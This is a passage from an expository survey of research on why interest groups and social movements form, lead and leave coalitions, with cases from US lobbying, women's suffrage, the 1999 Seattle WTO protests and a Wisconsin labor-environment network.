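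Members with different reasons for joining also do different amounts of work. The core members care most about the outcome and run the coalition. Specialists help with a particular part of the effort, such as giving technical advice on one section of a bill. "Tag-alongs", as Hula calls them, contribute little more than their names. Heaney and Leifeld (2017) report in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that earlier research by Hula and Hojnacki found that a group's role depends partly on how much it cares about the issue and how taking part would affect its reputation among other groups.

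This division of labor helps explain why coalitions can be so large. A tag-along contributes almost no staff time and may still get most of the side benefits. Its name can also be useful to the coalition, especially if the group is well known or represents an important industry or an ethnic minority.

A coalition would get nothing done if every member left the work to the others. Hojnacki studied this problem in *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances* (1998), using data on coalitions formed around five issues. Lobbyists want a good reputation with their allies, which gives them a reason to do their share, but only if the allies can see who is working. Hojnacki found that groups were less likely to leave the work to others when the coalition coordinated its members' activities and the partners interacted often. Groups that intend to work hard may also prefer coalitions with more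 coordination, so coordination may not explain the whole difference.

### When groups work alone

Hojnacki's earlier article, *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, compares groups that made different choices, using interviews with their representatives and a probit analysis, a kind of regression for yes-or-no decisions.

The drawbacks of joining tended to outweigh the benefits when a group had a narrow interest in the issue, or when its potential allies seemed to have little to contribute. A company that wants one line of a tax bill changed, for example, may be able to get it quietly, and partners would only add their own demands. Coalitions looked much more attractive when they included an organization that others considered pivotal to success, or when the group faced strong organized opposition. Groups with "expressive" interests, which mainly promote values or causes,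 also stood to benefit, and these would include many movement organizations.

The result on opposition has held up well. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (2025) reports a survey of more than 2,000 lobbyists in all fifty US states, in which powerful opposition was the best predictor of how many coalitions a group joined. The lobbyists more often joined coalitions to get a proposal adopted than to stop one, which complicates the view that threats bring groups together. A strong opponent can evidently make allies useful to a group that is trying to get its own proposal adopted.

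In the same survey, groups that joined many coalitions saw themselves as more powerful than groups that joined few. Coalitions may have made these groups powerful, or powerful groups may have received more invitations. Either way, the finding fits poorly with the idea that coalitions are mainly for groups that fear for their survival.

Hojnacki and, in Brussels, Beyers and De Bruycker found that groups joined coalitions more often when many similar groups competed for support. Yet under Hojnacki's model, these groups should be the most concerned about keeping a distinct identity. Either groups worry less about their identity than the model assumes, or competition increases the benefits of having allies more than it increases that worry.

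### Bargaining with an opponent

Some coalitions include groups that want different laws. *Interest Group Competition and Coalition Formation* (Holyoke 2009) uses "competition" to mean this conflict over policy rather than rivalry for donors. Competing lobbyists can fight, which drains the resources of both, or agree on a joint position and pool their resources.

Suppose a conservation group wants to cut logging in a national forest by 40 percent and a timber association wants no cut. A committee chair tells them that only a bill they both support will advance. Their lobbyists might settle on a 15 percent cut. Each would then have to defend that figure to members who wanted something else, but would gain the chair's goodwill and a useful ally. In Holyoke's model, lobbyists make the same trade-off between what their members want, what legislators want, and the resources they could gain by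 cooperating.

Holyoke tested the model by interviewing lobbyists on six issues that Congress took up between 1999 and 2002. Members had limited power to constrain the positions their lobbyists took. Pressure from legislators and competing groups had more influence, and it pushed lobbyists to support joint positions that their members did not want. With only six issues, it is hard to say how much this result depends on the particular legislators and bills involved.

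If Holyoke is right, it matters whose gains and losses enter the inequality. A lobbyist who needs the committee chair's goodwill next year may accept a bargain that the group's members would reject. Professional staff can probably do this more easily in a trade association, whose members seldom follow each bill, than in a movement organization, whose supporters joined because of the issue. If so, coalitions between opponents should be rarer among movement organizations than Holyoke's evidence suggests.

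Even professional lobbyists do not always compromise. Holyoke interviewed 83 lobbyists for a later book, *Competitive Interests*, and asks why some feel compelled to fight stronger and wealthier groups when they know they will lose. A plausible answer is that members forgive a defeat more easily than a concession. In *The Logic of Brokerage*, Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues describe a similar risk for groups that cultivate ties with their opponents. These groups may become political insiders on many issues but damage their reputation and alienate their members.

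### Which members lead

Groups that join a coalition also choose how much work to do for it. Heaney and Leifeld studied this choice among 171 of the most active groups in US health policy. They identified 80 coalitions that included at least five of these groups and interviewed representatives of 74 of those coalitions. Each representative picked out the leaders from a list of the coalition's members, counting informal work as well as formal positions.

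On average, a group belonged to 6.25 of the coalitions and led 1.53, so about a quarter of memberships involved leading. In the Health Benefits Coalition, which included business associations and insurers, 8 of the 12 members were leaders, compared with about 5 percent of members in the Coalition to Fight Sexually Transmitted Diseases.

Heaney and Leifeld expected groups to do more in coalitions that crossed party lines, because bipartisan support suggests that a coalition can win. To measure each group's partisan lean, they asked 95 congressional staff members which groups they dealt with regularly and found reliable. A group's score was the number of Republicans who named it minus the number of Democrats who did. A coalition's partisan diversity was the standard deviation of its members' scores, which is larger when the scores are more spread out. Across coalitions, this figure ranged from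 1.34 to 9.78.

One extra point of diversity was associated with about 30 percent higher odds that a member was a leader. For a member with a 25 percent chance of leading, that means a chance of about 30 percent. The result appeared in every version of the analysis, including one that excluded founders, who held 102 of the 271 leadership roles. Differences in the members' ages, lobbying budgets or types of organization showed no such association.

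Heaney and Leifeld also counted the other coalitions that a group shared with its partners. A group one standard deviation above the average on this measure had 40 to 50 percent higher odds of leading. This is some support for the view that ties matter, but the effect was statistically significant only when they controlled for the number of coalitions each group belonged to. Groups with many memberships have more ties, and probably less time to lead any one coalition.

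The finding on party lines is more robust, though its meaning is uncertain. Each coalition had a single informant, and Heaney and Leifeld acknowledge that contributions may be easier to notice when the members are very different. The data also cover only groups that had already joined, so any groups that stayed away because they disliked the mix of partners do not count against diversity.

The number of members leading a coalition did not clearly differ between coalitions fighting a hostile bill and those pursuing a gain. If threats do lead groups to join coalitions, those groups may be lending their names more than contributing work.

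These interviews date from 2003 and 2004, and American lobbying has become more partisan since. The political scientist Jesse Crosson finds that groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to unite their party's coalition (Grossmann 2025, *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, podcast). Heaney and Leifeld expect cross-party coalitions to bring greater benefits as polarization grows. But groups now also find it harder to justify partners from the other party to their own side, so such coalitions could become less common even as they become more valuable.

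### What a coalition tells a legislator

A common explanation for the appeal of diverse coalitions is that they give legislators information. If groups that usually disagree have worked out a common position, the policy is probably a good one. Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, uses a mathematical model to show that this holds only under some conditions. Under others, a legislator learns less from a coalition of unlike groups than from the same groups separately.

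In the model, two groups are on the same side of a debate but prefer different versions of a policy. Neither knows whether its version would work. Each can pay for a study, whose results it can hide but not fake. A legislator cares only about quality and will adopt a version if it seems more likely to work than the alternative, which may be the status quo or an opponent's proposal. If the groups form a coalition, they must back the same version, and they see each other's results before deciding what to show the legislator.

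In one calculation, Dodyk assumes that any version has a 25 percent chance of being good and that a favorable study raises this chance to 60 percent. Two favorable studies of the same version would then raise it to 87 percent.

Suppose first that the alternative is strong, so the legislator wants to be 80 percent sure. One favorable study is not enough, so both groups must study the same version to persuade the legislator. Very similar groups might settle on a version without a coalition. Groups that are further apart need a coalition to agree on a compromise, and they can then show the legislator both studies. Here the coalition provides more information, and everyone benefits. If the groups are too far apart, no compromise is worth the effort and neither lobbies.

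If the alternative is weak, the legislator might need to be only 40 percent sure, so one favorable study is enough. If the groups lobby separately, each studies its own version and has to reveal a favorable result to compete with the other. In a coalition, one group studies the compromise version, and if the result is unfavorable, the other group studies it again. They show the legislator a favorable result if they get one and withhold any unfavorable one. The legislator cannot tell whether a missing study was unfavorable or was never done.

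The table shows the results for this second case. Each group values its own version at 100. When the groups are close, each values the other's version at 90 and the compromise at 97.5. When they are far apart, these values are 0 and 75. The gains exclude the price of the studies, but this does not change the comparison.

| | Lobbying separately | In a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some version passes | 51% | 45% |
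| Chance that a version that passes is good | 60% | 51% |
| Each group's average gain if they are close | 48 | 44 |
| Each group's average gain if they are far apart | 26 | 34 |

Groups with similar aims do better lobbying separately, because either group's version of a bill suits both, and offering two versions makes it more likely that one will pass. Groups with very different aims do better lobbying together, because a compromise protects each from the other's version. The legislator would prefer them to compete in both cases, because a version that passes is then more likely to be good.

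Dodyk argues that researchers have assumed, without testing, that coalitions pool what their members know. His alternative also needs testing, and it leaves out other lobbyists, who might publish an unfavorable study that the coalition would rather hide.

*An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions*, a set of slides by Dodyk on the same model, uses the example of the US Climate Action Partnership, which joined companies such as BP and Caterpillar with environmental groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund. In 2009 the partnership proposed a cap on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. The plan was a compromise, with weak targets and free permits. It became the model for a bill that passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. Legislators could see that the partners had agreed, but could not tell from the agreement alone whether they had found a good policy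 or merely traded concessions.

### When unlike partners win

Groups have more reason to join diverse coalitions if those coalitions win, whatever legislators learn from them. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk examined 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She looked at the mix of interests in each coalition, such as business associations and nongovernmental organizations, and at whether it got the policy it wanted.

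More diverse coalitions were more successful than uniform ones on salient issues, meaning those that got a lot of attention from lobbyists, but less successful on obscure issues.

Junk gives two reasons for this pattern. When many lobbyists are active on an issue, policymakers worry about the political consequences of deciding without broad support, so a mixed coalition reassures them. The pressure also gives the coalition's members a stronger incentive to overcome their differences. On an obscure issue, few people will notice whether support is broad, and the partners still have to manage their disagreements. In the inequality, dissimilar partners nearly always raise A and M, but they raise P only when policymakers are looking for broad support.

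A group following this logic would seek unlike partners in a crowded fight and similar ones on a technical matter, but it would be unwise to apply that advice everywhere. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined joint comments on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions with varied types of organizations, but coalitions had more influence when salience was low.

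The two results may not conflict. Junk studied how the effect of diversity changes with salience, while Dwidar studied the influence of coalitions in general. The officials being lobbied also differ. An agency writing a technical rule may want expertise more than political cover, and varied organizations can supply that expertise on a subject few others are following. A preference for expertise would also explain why Dwidar found no advantage for bipartisan coalitions. Heaney and Leifeld likewise expect partisan diversity to matter less to agencies insulated from elections.

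Dwidar's later book reaches a similar conclusion about groups that work for social, racial and economic justice. Coalitions succeeded consistently only if their members had diverse backgrounds and specialties and their structure helped them learn and adapt. Justice groups have much to gain from a partner's skills, since only 25 percent employ lobbyists, compared with 54 percent of mainstream interest groups, and fewer than 30 percent have legal staff, compared with 50 percent.

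Dwidar's evidence is much stronger for the value of varied organizations than for the value of ideological distance, because a lawyer and an organizer can have the same politics despite their different skills. The evidence is compatible with the view that groups should choose partners who agree with them.

The evidence is also mixed on whether coalitions help groups win. Dwidar lists four earlier studies that found no relationship between coalitions and success or a negative one, and five that found a positive one. The effect is hard to measure partly because groups form coalitions when the opposition is strong, as Hojnacki and the survey of state lobbyists both found. Suppose that coalitions win 30 percent of hard fights and 80 percent of easy ones, while lone groups win 20 percent of hard fights and 70 percent of easy ones. If nine in ten coalitions are in hard fights and nine in ten lone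 groups are in easy ones, coalitions win 35 percent of the time overall and lone groups win 65 percent, even though a coalition helps in both kinds of fight.

### The incentive to join

Pritoni and colleagues conclude that ideological affinity and the salience of the issue are among the main influences on whether groups form or join coalitions. Groups seem to prefer partners who resemble them, even though different partners might improve their chances on salient issues.

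The inequality suggests why. A group that joins a coalition has to compromise and answer awkward questions from its supporters, while everyone on its side shares the better chance of winning. A coalition can therefore attract too few members even when the benefit to its side as a whole outweighs what it takes to run.

The difficulty of forming diverse coalitions is also a reason for caution about their success, because groups may attempt them only when their prospects are unusually good. Junk's comparison of salient and obscure issues reduces this concern, since diverse coalitions are hard to form on both but did better only on the salient ones. Some concern remains because groups may be choosier about their partners on some issues than on others.

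Junk found that well-funded groups gain less from cooperation than poorer groups do but often join coalitions anyway. Junk suggests that working with disadvantaged organizations may improve well-funded groups' public image, which would make R negative. Alternatively, groups may trade support across many issues, so that the benefits even out over time.

If groups do trade support this way, a group might accept a loss on this year's bill because it expects its partner's help on next year's. Its decision then depends on both the current bill and how far it trusts its partner to return the favor.

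## Whether a common threat can overcome disagreement

If groups weigh the value of winning against the drawbacks of working with people they disagree with, a large enough threat should unite any two groups that fear it, because the threat makes winning more valuable. Sociologists who emphasize threats expect roughly this, but those who emphasize ideology expect a crisis to unite groups only if their differences were small to begin with or have since shrunk.

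A single coalition between groups that disagree isn't enough to show whether a common threat can overcome disagreement. Suppose a state has 100 pairs of groups with similar views and 100 pairs with very different views. In a normal year, 20 of the similar pairs and 2 of the different pairs work together. Then the legislature takes up a bill that threatens all the groups.

| | Similar pairs working together | Different pairs working together |
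|---|---|---|
| Before the bill | 20 | 2 |
| After the bill, if the threat overcomes disagreement | 40 | 35 |
| After the bill, if the threat helps all pairs in proportion | 40 | 4 |
| After the bill, if the threat helps only similar pairs | 40 | 2 |

Suppose a threat raises the number of coalitions from 20 to 40 among similar pairs of groups, and from 2 to 4 among an equal number of dissimilar pairs. Similar pairs are still ten times as likely to cooperate, so disagreement matters as much as before. But a researcher writing a case study of one of the two new coalitions between dissimilar groups would probably report that the threat had overcome their disagreement.

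Nobody seems to have collected data quite like these, but a few researchers have studied movements in which both the threat and the disagreement are visible.

### Suffragists and temperance women

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), founded in 1874, campaigned against alcohol. By the late nineteenth century it had more members than any other women's organization in the United States, including the suffrage organizations, according to the Library of Congress' *Temperance and Suffrage Movement Collections Connections* (2023). It was an obvious ally for suffragists, but most of its members were moderate or conservative, and votes for women were then a radical demand.

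McCammon and Campbell (2002) studied how suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) came to form coalitions. According to Van Dyke and Amos's summary of the study, conflicting ideas about gender roles kept them apart at first. Suffragists then began to stress the differences between men and women, and argued that women had special knowledge that would be valuable in politics. This gave them more common ground with the WCTU, and the two began to work together.

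That seems to favor the ideological view, but Van Dyke and Amos also cite the same study as evidence that threats encourage coalitions. How far it supports the ideological view depends largely on how the threats and the change of rhetoric were related.

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) endorsed suffrage in 1881, according to the National Park Service, but its convention the next year conceded that many state organizations did not see the vote as a priority. *The Illinois WCTU and Suffrage* (Suffrage 2020 Illinois, 2020) reports that legislative defeats and slow progress against alcohol then made the organization more committed to suffrage. The defeats showed that legislators had little to fear from women who could not vote. The WCTU's president, Frances Willard, argued that women needed the ballot for "home protection". According to the League of Women Voters of Illinois, this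 argument won over many women who were not persuaded by appeals to fairness.

So defeats may have helped bring the movements together by changing what temperance women thought about the vote. If so, the threat reduced the disagreement between the movements rather than leading them to work together despite it.

This possibility also makes the statistics harder to interpret. Suppose that suffragists adopt the new rhetoric in half of the states that have had a defeat and in a tenth of the others, and that coalitions form in 20 percent of states with the new rhetoric and 4 percent of states without it, whether or not there has been a defeat. Coalitions would then form in 12 percent of states after a defeat and in 5.6 percent of the others. A researcher who compared only states with the same rhetoric would conclude that defeats made no difference, although they had more than doubled the rate of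 coalitions.

Researchers can measure rhetoric. *Explaining Suffrage Mobilization* (2006) uses data on state suffrage movements between 1892 and 1919 to compare arguments based on justice, societal reform and home protection. To separate the effect of rhetoric from that of defeat, a researcher would also have to compare the date of each change in argument with the dates of the movement's defeats in that state.

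Dates also matter because the alliance itself created danger. Suffrage leaders Carrie Chapman Catt and Abigail Scott Duniway at one point thought the WCTU was harming their cause because the liquor lobby was such a powerful enemy. In Oregon, opponents of suffrage stoked fears that women's votes would put an end to alcohol, according to the Oregon Secretary of State. If working with temperance women provoked the brewers, hostile lobbying would be common wherever coalitions existed, even if the lobbying had caused none of the coalitions.

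The partners also kept disagreeing about priorities. Anna Howard Shaw, who came to lead the WCTU's suffrage department and later the largest suffrage organization, recalled that when a temperance woman at an 1888 lecture asked whether suffrage was more important than prohibition, she replied, "yes, a hundred times more". Susan B. Anthony had given her first public speech to a temperance meeting, but by 1875 she wanted to campaign on the vote alone. The WCTU's local unions could choose their own causes, and the Library of Congress notes that they never reached a consensus on suffrage. As in Haydu's pure food coalition, which the WCTU also joined, partners could want the same law for different reasons, and the only agreement that mattered was that women should vote.

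### Why a crisis might ease rivalry

The pro-choice organizations that Staggenborg (1986) studied all wanted abortion to be legal, so they had no such disagreement to overcome. They formed coalitions when they faced threats, such as possible cuts to abortion funding under Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. They also did so when they saw opportunities, for example when states loosened their anti-abortion laws.

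Staggenborg argues that rival groups cooperate more easily when a win or a loss seems near, because supporters give more, the groups compete less for money, and they have something urgent to do together. In quieter times, supporters should give less and the groups should compete more.

A crisis gives rival groups more money to compete for, but it can also make losing a share of that money less dangerous. Suppose two groups each need $400,000 a year to keep their offices open. In a quiet year, supporters give $900,000, and each group gets half. If a joint campaign shifted a tenth of all donations from one group to the other, the loser would have $360,000, which is too little to survive. In a crisis, supporters give $1.5 million. Losing a tenth of all donations would then take $150,000 from the group but leave it with $600,000.

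The crisis therefore makes cooperation safer only if leaders care more about survival than about growth, as many probably do. Leaders who most want to run the movement's biggest group would have more reason than before to guard their donors.

Donations also can't do much about a real difference in goals. At most, they let each group pay for its own program as well as the joint one, so it gives up less. But Staggenborg argued that when groups have few members in common, misunderstandings make their ideological differences worse, and that better communication might prevent these misunderstandings. A crisis that puts rival leaders in the same room every week could clear up disagreements of this kind. This may be why threats can seem to end differences that had kept groups apart for years.

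### Cleveland and Buenos Aires

Reger (2002) studied Cleveland chapters of the National Organization for Women (NOW) that had divided along class lines. When abortion opponents tried to close local clinics, the chapters formed a cross-class coalition with each other and with other groups in the city.

This is good evidence that a threat can bring together people who had chosen to organize separately, but weaker evidence that it can overcome ideological disagreement. The chapters already agreed on abortion rights, which their shared national organization supported, so they could oppose a campaign to close Cleveland's clinics without settling what divided them. A harder test would have been a threat that mattered to all the chapters but to which they wanted to respond differently.

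*Crisis as a Catalyst for Cooperation?* (Borland 2010) comes closer to such a test. The chapter examines women's groups in Buenos Aires that differed in ideology and identity. According to Van Dyke and Amos, Argentina's political and economic crises led some of these groups to overcome their differences and work together.

All the groups lived through the same crises, so the crises alone can't explain why only some joined. If the groups that stayed out had views furthest from the rest, the case would support the ideological view, because the crises would have united only groups that were already fairly close. But they may have stayed out for practical reasons. In an earlier comparison of women's organizations in the same city, Borland (2008) found that groups with broad goals and a clear division of labor were more likely to join coalitions. A division of labor helps because it lets a group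 send somebody to the meetings. A small collective in which everyone does everything may have stayed out because it had nobody to send, even if it had no objection to the other groups.

Staggenborg's mechanism also has difficulty explaining the Buenos Aires case, because an economic crisis probably did not increase donations. If a shared grievance united the groups instead, threats can work in at least two ways, and researchers need to know which one operated to predict how long the effect will last.

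### Pressure that divides

Some scholars expect pressure to make disagreement worse. In *The Rise of the Independent Woman Suffrage Movement*, Sapiro (2020) cites psychological research in which stress activated people's existing prejudices and stereotypes. Sapiro argues that opposition can therefore sharpen differences within a movement, especially when it strains the movement's resources.

Sapiro's case is the American antislavery movement. Many early advocates of women's rights worked in it, and during the Civil War they set their own cause aside for abolition. After slavery ended in 1865, the partners had to decide what to campaign for next. Many of the male leaders supported votes for women in principle, but only "eventually". Votes for Black men were already unpopular, and referendums on them had repeatedly failed. One of the better arguments for them was that Black men had fought for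 the country, which did not help the case for women's votes.

The women's rights advocates became increasingly isolated. Wendell Phillips, a leading abolitionist, worked with others to take away the little funding they had and their access to friendly newspapers. In 1869 and 1870, most of the old coalition rejected woman suffrage, and many suffrage advocates left to form their own organizations.

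These partners had worked together for decades and agreed on a great deal, so neither ideological distance nor a lack of ties can easily explain the break. Stress may have contributed, and Sapiro describes bitterness, but most research on the psychology of stress concerns individuals. There is a simpler explanation. The partners had come to believe that only one group could win the vote soon, and that including the other would endanger that win. Public hostility threatened both groups, but it also gave them a reason to separate.

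Comparing this case with the others suggests that a threat's effect depends on what the groups have to do about it. In Cleveland, the groups were defending the same clinics, and every extra defender helped. But when people think a joint campaign will weaken the case for their own cause, a greater threat may make them less willing to join one.

### Combining the case studies

McCammon and Van Dyke (2010) combined a wide range of cases in a meta-analysis because each case has its peculiarities. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which starts from a table showing which conditions, such as a threat or plentiful resources, were present in each case.

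Van Dyke and Amos report that congruent ideology was a critical condition for coalitions. It was sometimes sufficient, and it often worked together with plentiful resources. Whittier reports in *Rethinking Coalitions* that coalitions needed either aligned ideologies or a threat to the movement's goals, and that most grew out of aligned ideologies. A shared threat could lead to a coalition by activating ties that organizations already had, but it did not produce one across a substantial ideological difference.

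These results suggest that a common threat can bring groups into coalition even when they don't agree, but not when they actively oppose each other. Whittier distinguishes between movements whose ideologies are congruent, neutral or opposed, and threats should matter most for the neutral ones. That fits Van Dyke's finding that threats to many constituencies led campus groups from different movements to form coalitions.

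The results also suggest that a common threat is less able than shared ideology to bring groups together on its own, since the process Whittier describes depends on earlier ties between them. This would fit the haste of most crises, because groups that share only a danger have to trust each other more quickly than groups that already agree.

Published case studies probably can't support conclusions this strong, though, because most describe coalitions that formed. Suppose a table lists ten cases, all of them coalitions that formed, six with a shared ideology and four with a common threat. Ideology and threat would both pass a test of sufficiency, because a coalition formed every time either was present. Any other trait found in these cases would also pass, even if it had no effect on whether coalitions formed.

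The claim that coalitions need either an aligned ideology or a threat is easier to defend, because researchers can test it using only successful cases. But the claim will pass that test easily if movements nearly always face some threat. A meta-analysis also depends on what the original researchers chose to write about. A historian interested in friendships between leaders may not have mentioned the budget, so whoever codes the case has to guess whether money was plentiful.

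Whether two groups seem ideologically aligned can depend on when researchers classify them. A researcher would classify suffragists and temperance women as divided before the change of rhetoric, but as aligned when they joined forces. If researchers tend to classify groups when a coalition forms, some coalitions that began with a threat will seem to have grown from agreement, and shared ideology will look more important than it was.

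### A common enemy without a coalition

American feminists and religious conservatives both campaigned against pornography in the 1980s, but Whittier concluded that they didn't form a coalition. Whittier based this conclusion on congressional hearings between 1981 and 1991, briefs in Supreme Court cases, and archives. Writers on coalitions have widely cited the two groups as the only ideological opponents to form one, which would make them an exception to the finding about substantial differences.

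The conservative and feminist movements both wanted to reduce or eliminate pornography. Conservatives objected to its depiction of sex outside marriage and saw it as part of a wider challenge to the family. They wanted broader obscenity laws and stricter enforcement. Feminists opposed it for different reasons and supported different laws. The movements had no earlier ties, did not agree on a common message and took no collective action. They met mostly because they were lobbying the same parts of government, and most of the little direct cooperation between them was partial or covert.

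Whittier calls such movements "collaborative adversaries". Each side risked its reputation among its own allies by seeming too friendly with the other, so both kept their distance in public. Whittier argues that they could have become full coalition partners only by changing their ideology, breaking with their larger movements, or both.

This supports the view that a common enemy is not enough, but the conclusion depends partly on how "coalition" is defined. Whittier reserves the word for movements whose ideologies are congruent or neutral, so ideological opponents who cooperate count as collaborative adversaries, however closely they work together. The conclusion about pornography holds even under a looser definition, because the two movements hardly pooled anything, but conclusions about other cases might not. For example, if environmental groups and oil companies openly pooled money to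 fight the same rule, most people would call it a coalition, even though neither side had changed its mind about oil.

### Before and after the same shock

Like the test of brokers, a better test could start from a list of possible partners, but it would cover several states and measure the ideological distance between each pair in advance. Researchers would then wait for a shock that hit only some of the states, and compare how cooperation changed at each distance in the affected and unaffected states. They would give pairs that never allied the same weight as those that did.

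Arizona's 2010 immigration law, SB 1070, could have been the kind of shock that brings rival groups together. *Queer Alliances* examines how coalitions like those formed in Arizona after the law unite and fracture. To tell whether the law overcame disagreement, a researcher would also need to know how often similar pairs of groups joined forces over the same years in states without such a law.

The study would have to be large. If 2 percent of distant pairs normally cooperate and a threat doubles that to 4 percent, researchers would need about 1,100 pairs under threat and as many without one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Fifty organizations form 1,225 pairs, but each organization appears in 49 of them, so one that cooperates unusually often could produce much of the result. Studying several hundred organizations across many states would make this much less likely.

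Researchers should also measure ideological distance again after the shock but before any coalition forms. If distant groups moved closer first, as the suffragists and the WCTU seem to have done, the threat worked by changing their positions. The threat overcame disagreement if the groups joined forces while still as far apart as before.

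## One-off alliances and lasting coalitions

Two groups that are far apart ideologically may still be able to march together, because they only have to agree on a few things, such as a date, a route and a slogan. To run a permanent campaign, they also have to agree on a strategy, on how to raise and divide money, and on who speaks for everyone. Researchers probably disagree about why coalitions form partly because they have studied such different arrangements.

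Van Dyke and Amos use this difference to explain why Haydu found that the pure food campaign did not need a shared ideology, although many other scholars have found that agreement matters. They suggest that groups in a loose or ad hoc alliance need less in common than groups whose delegates attend meetings and plan events together. Local coalitions often involve a lot of contact, so they may need more agreement than a loose national alliance.

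A loose coalition can last a long time, though. The pure food campaign lasted about 26 years. A coalition for a single event can also involve close work. Rucht (2017) points out in *Exploring the Backstage* that the organizers of a mass demonstration make countless phone calls and hold numerous meetings with potential contributors and donors. How much partners need to agree may therefore depend more on how closely they work together than on how long the coalition lasts.

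### Attempts that failed in Seattle

In late 1999, more than 30,000 people came to Seattle to protest a meeting of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The *WTO History Project*, an online archive, lists more than 1,400 organizations that opposed the meeting. Levi and Murphy studied both successful and failed attempts to form event coalitions for these protests. All the groups faced the same meeting in the same city, so the meeting can't explain why only some attempts succeeded.

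Levi and Murphy found that common interests and a shared framing of the issue were necessary for a partnership but not sufficient. The groups' representatives also had to expect to gain from pooling resources, and they had to make credible commitments to deliver what they had promised and to resolve the inevitable tensions between partners.

Promises can be harder to enforce in an event coalition than in an enduring one. Suppose a union has promised to lend two organizers to a joint campaign, but keeping them for its own work would be worth 10. If its partners' help is worth 4 a year and the coalition should last another five years, the union could lose 20 by breaking the promise. If the coalition ends with next month's march, the union loses only some of its reputation. Groups planning a single event have less to agree on, but they may therefore need more reason to trust each other at the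 start.

Expected gains and credibility are hard to measure. After a coalition fails, its members may remember doubting their partners more than they did at the time. If so, a researcher who relied on their memories would overestimate how much credibility mattered.

### Two groups that left

People for Fair Trade/Network Opposed to WTO was one of the main Seattle coalitions. It brought together unions, churches, students and environmental groups. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group from Washington, D.C., had a leading role. *Inside WTO Dissent* (Ghosh, 2001), a University of Washington paper, describes why two local groups left the coalition: the Northwest Labor and Employment Law Office (LELO), a workers' rights group, and the Community Coalition for Environmental Justice (CCEJ), which was led by people of color.

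LELO had belonged to the informal steering committee that began planning the protests in early 1999. The members argued that spring about what to call themselves. LELO's chair wanted "No to WTO", but a local union official feared such a hard line would alienate moderate groups. They settled on a name that included both positions. According to a staff organizer, the coalition's leader, Mike Dolan, later asked her to take down a "No to WTO" sign from the office because the coalition had "secured the left" and now had to appeal to moderates.

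Over the summer, Dolan hired staff, opened an office and replaced the committee with what he later described as a more hierarchical and "very unpopular" model. LELO asked for money to recruit in communities of color, but its requests went unanswered or led to promises that nobody kept. CCEJ asked to help plan a day of events on the environment, and its organizer was told to expect a call that never came. Both groups left that fall.

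Ghosh set out to prove that the coalition had excluded the two groups, and relied mainly on interviews with activists of color, so the paper gives much less of the organizers' side. Ghosh does acknowledge that the organizers were trying to satisfy large, influential groups that could bring many people to the protests.

The case fits Levi and Murphy's findings fairly well. LELO opposed the WTO and hoped to benefit from the larger coalition's money, but it learned not to rely on promises of help. Dolan's coalition may have expected little from LELO, because national unions and environmental groups could bring far more marchers. The two sides also disagreed about whether to reject the WTO outright, so their interests and framing may not have matched well enough from the start.

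LELO then formed the Workers' Voices Coalition with groups it had worked with before. The coalition first met in late September, about two months before the protests, and raised more than $15,000 to bring nine workers from abroad to a conference on women and globalization. It also got those workers onto the stage at a rally held by the AFL-CIO, the union federation. Evidently, LELO could still cooperate with the larger groups on a single appearance after it had given up on planning the protests with them.

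A successful march can make an alliance look much closer than it is, and even the partners who stayed may have had little to do with each other. The article *Blue-Green Coalitions* argues that the unions and the major environmental organizations hardly worked together directly in Seattle. A later dispute over the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska badly damaged the alliance between the two movements.

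### One group plans, the others recruit

Dolan's unpopular model may have helped increase turnout. Van Dyke and Amos describe a 2001 study in which Jones and colleagues compared 14 protest events and found that coalitions mobilized more people when one organization led the planning and the others concentrated on mobilization.

This arrangement probably helps because fewer people have to agree on the details and each group can spend its time persuading its own members, who are more likely to listen to it than to outsiders. But 14 events are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, an organization that can plan a large protest by itself may also be famous enough to attract a crowd.

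A high turnout doesn't mean the partners will want to work together again. Groups that had no say in the planning may feel used, as LELO and CCEJ did. That may not matter to the organizers of a single march, but a standing coalition will need the same groups next year.

### The Dutch antiwar coalition

Organizers who oppose the same war can still quarrel enough to harm a protest against it. On February 15, 2003, 70,000 people marched in Amsterdam against the coming invasion of Iraq. *Quarrelling and Protesting* (2011) traces the preparations through interviews with organizers, newspaper coverage and a survey of marchers. The organizers' quarrels as they tried to form a coalition affected recruitment, media attention and who took part in the march.

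Van Dyke and Amos also cite a 2013 study by Van Stekelenburg and Boekkooi of a formal Dutch antiwar coalition, where conflicts over strategy and framing made it harder to mobilize people. Van Dyke and Amos take this as evidence that groups in closer coalitions need to agree on more.

It is hard to say how many marchers the quarrels kept away. About 20 million people protested around the world that day, so the Amsterdam march would probably have been large however badly its organizers got on. Comparing Amsterdam with cities where organizers worked together smoothly would help, provided the war was equally unpopular there.

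### Ten years in Wisconsin

A coalition formed for one march only has to last until the march is over, while partners in an enduring coalition have to keep deciding to stay. If a coalition has a 10 percent chance of breaking up each year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If the partners managed quarrels better and cut the yearly risk to 5 percent, that chance would rise to about 60 percent. Conditions that have little effect on whether groups join can therefore greatly affect how long they stay.

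The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, lasted ten years. According to Van Dyke and Amos, Obach (1999) found that the unions were pivotal to its survival because they provided support staff and means of communication. The network collapsed after those resources declined, and Obach also attributes the collapse to ideological differences and communication failures.

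A single case can't show how much each of these factors contributed, but they were probably connected. Unions and environmentalists probably had ideological differences from the beginning, so those differences alone don't explain why the network collapsed when it did. Paid staff could have kept the partners talking and dealt with misunderstandings early. Without them, the differences may have become harder to manage.

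If so, steady money matters more for keeping a coalition together than for starting one. Volunteers can often organize a founding meeting, but few can keep calling the same partners for ten years. The long-running arms campaigns have also relied on paid staff.

The network depended heavily on the unions for its resources, which made it vulnerable to their troubles. Dues from every partner would have reduced this risk, but they might have driven away the poorest groups.

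### How trust grew in Boston

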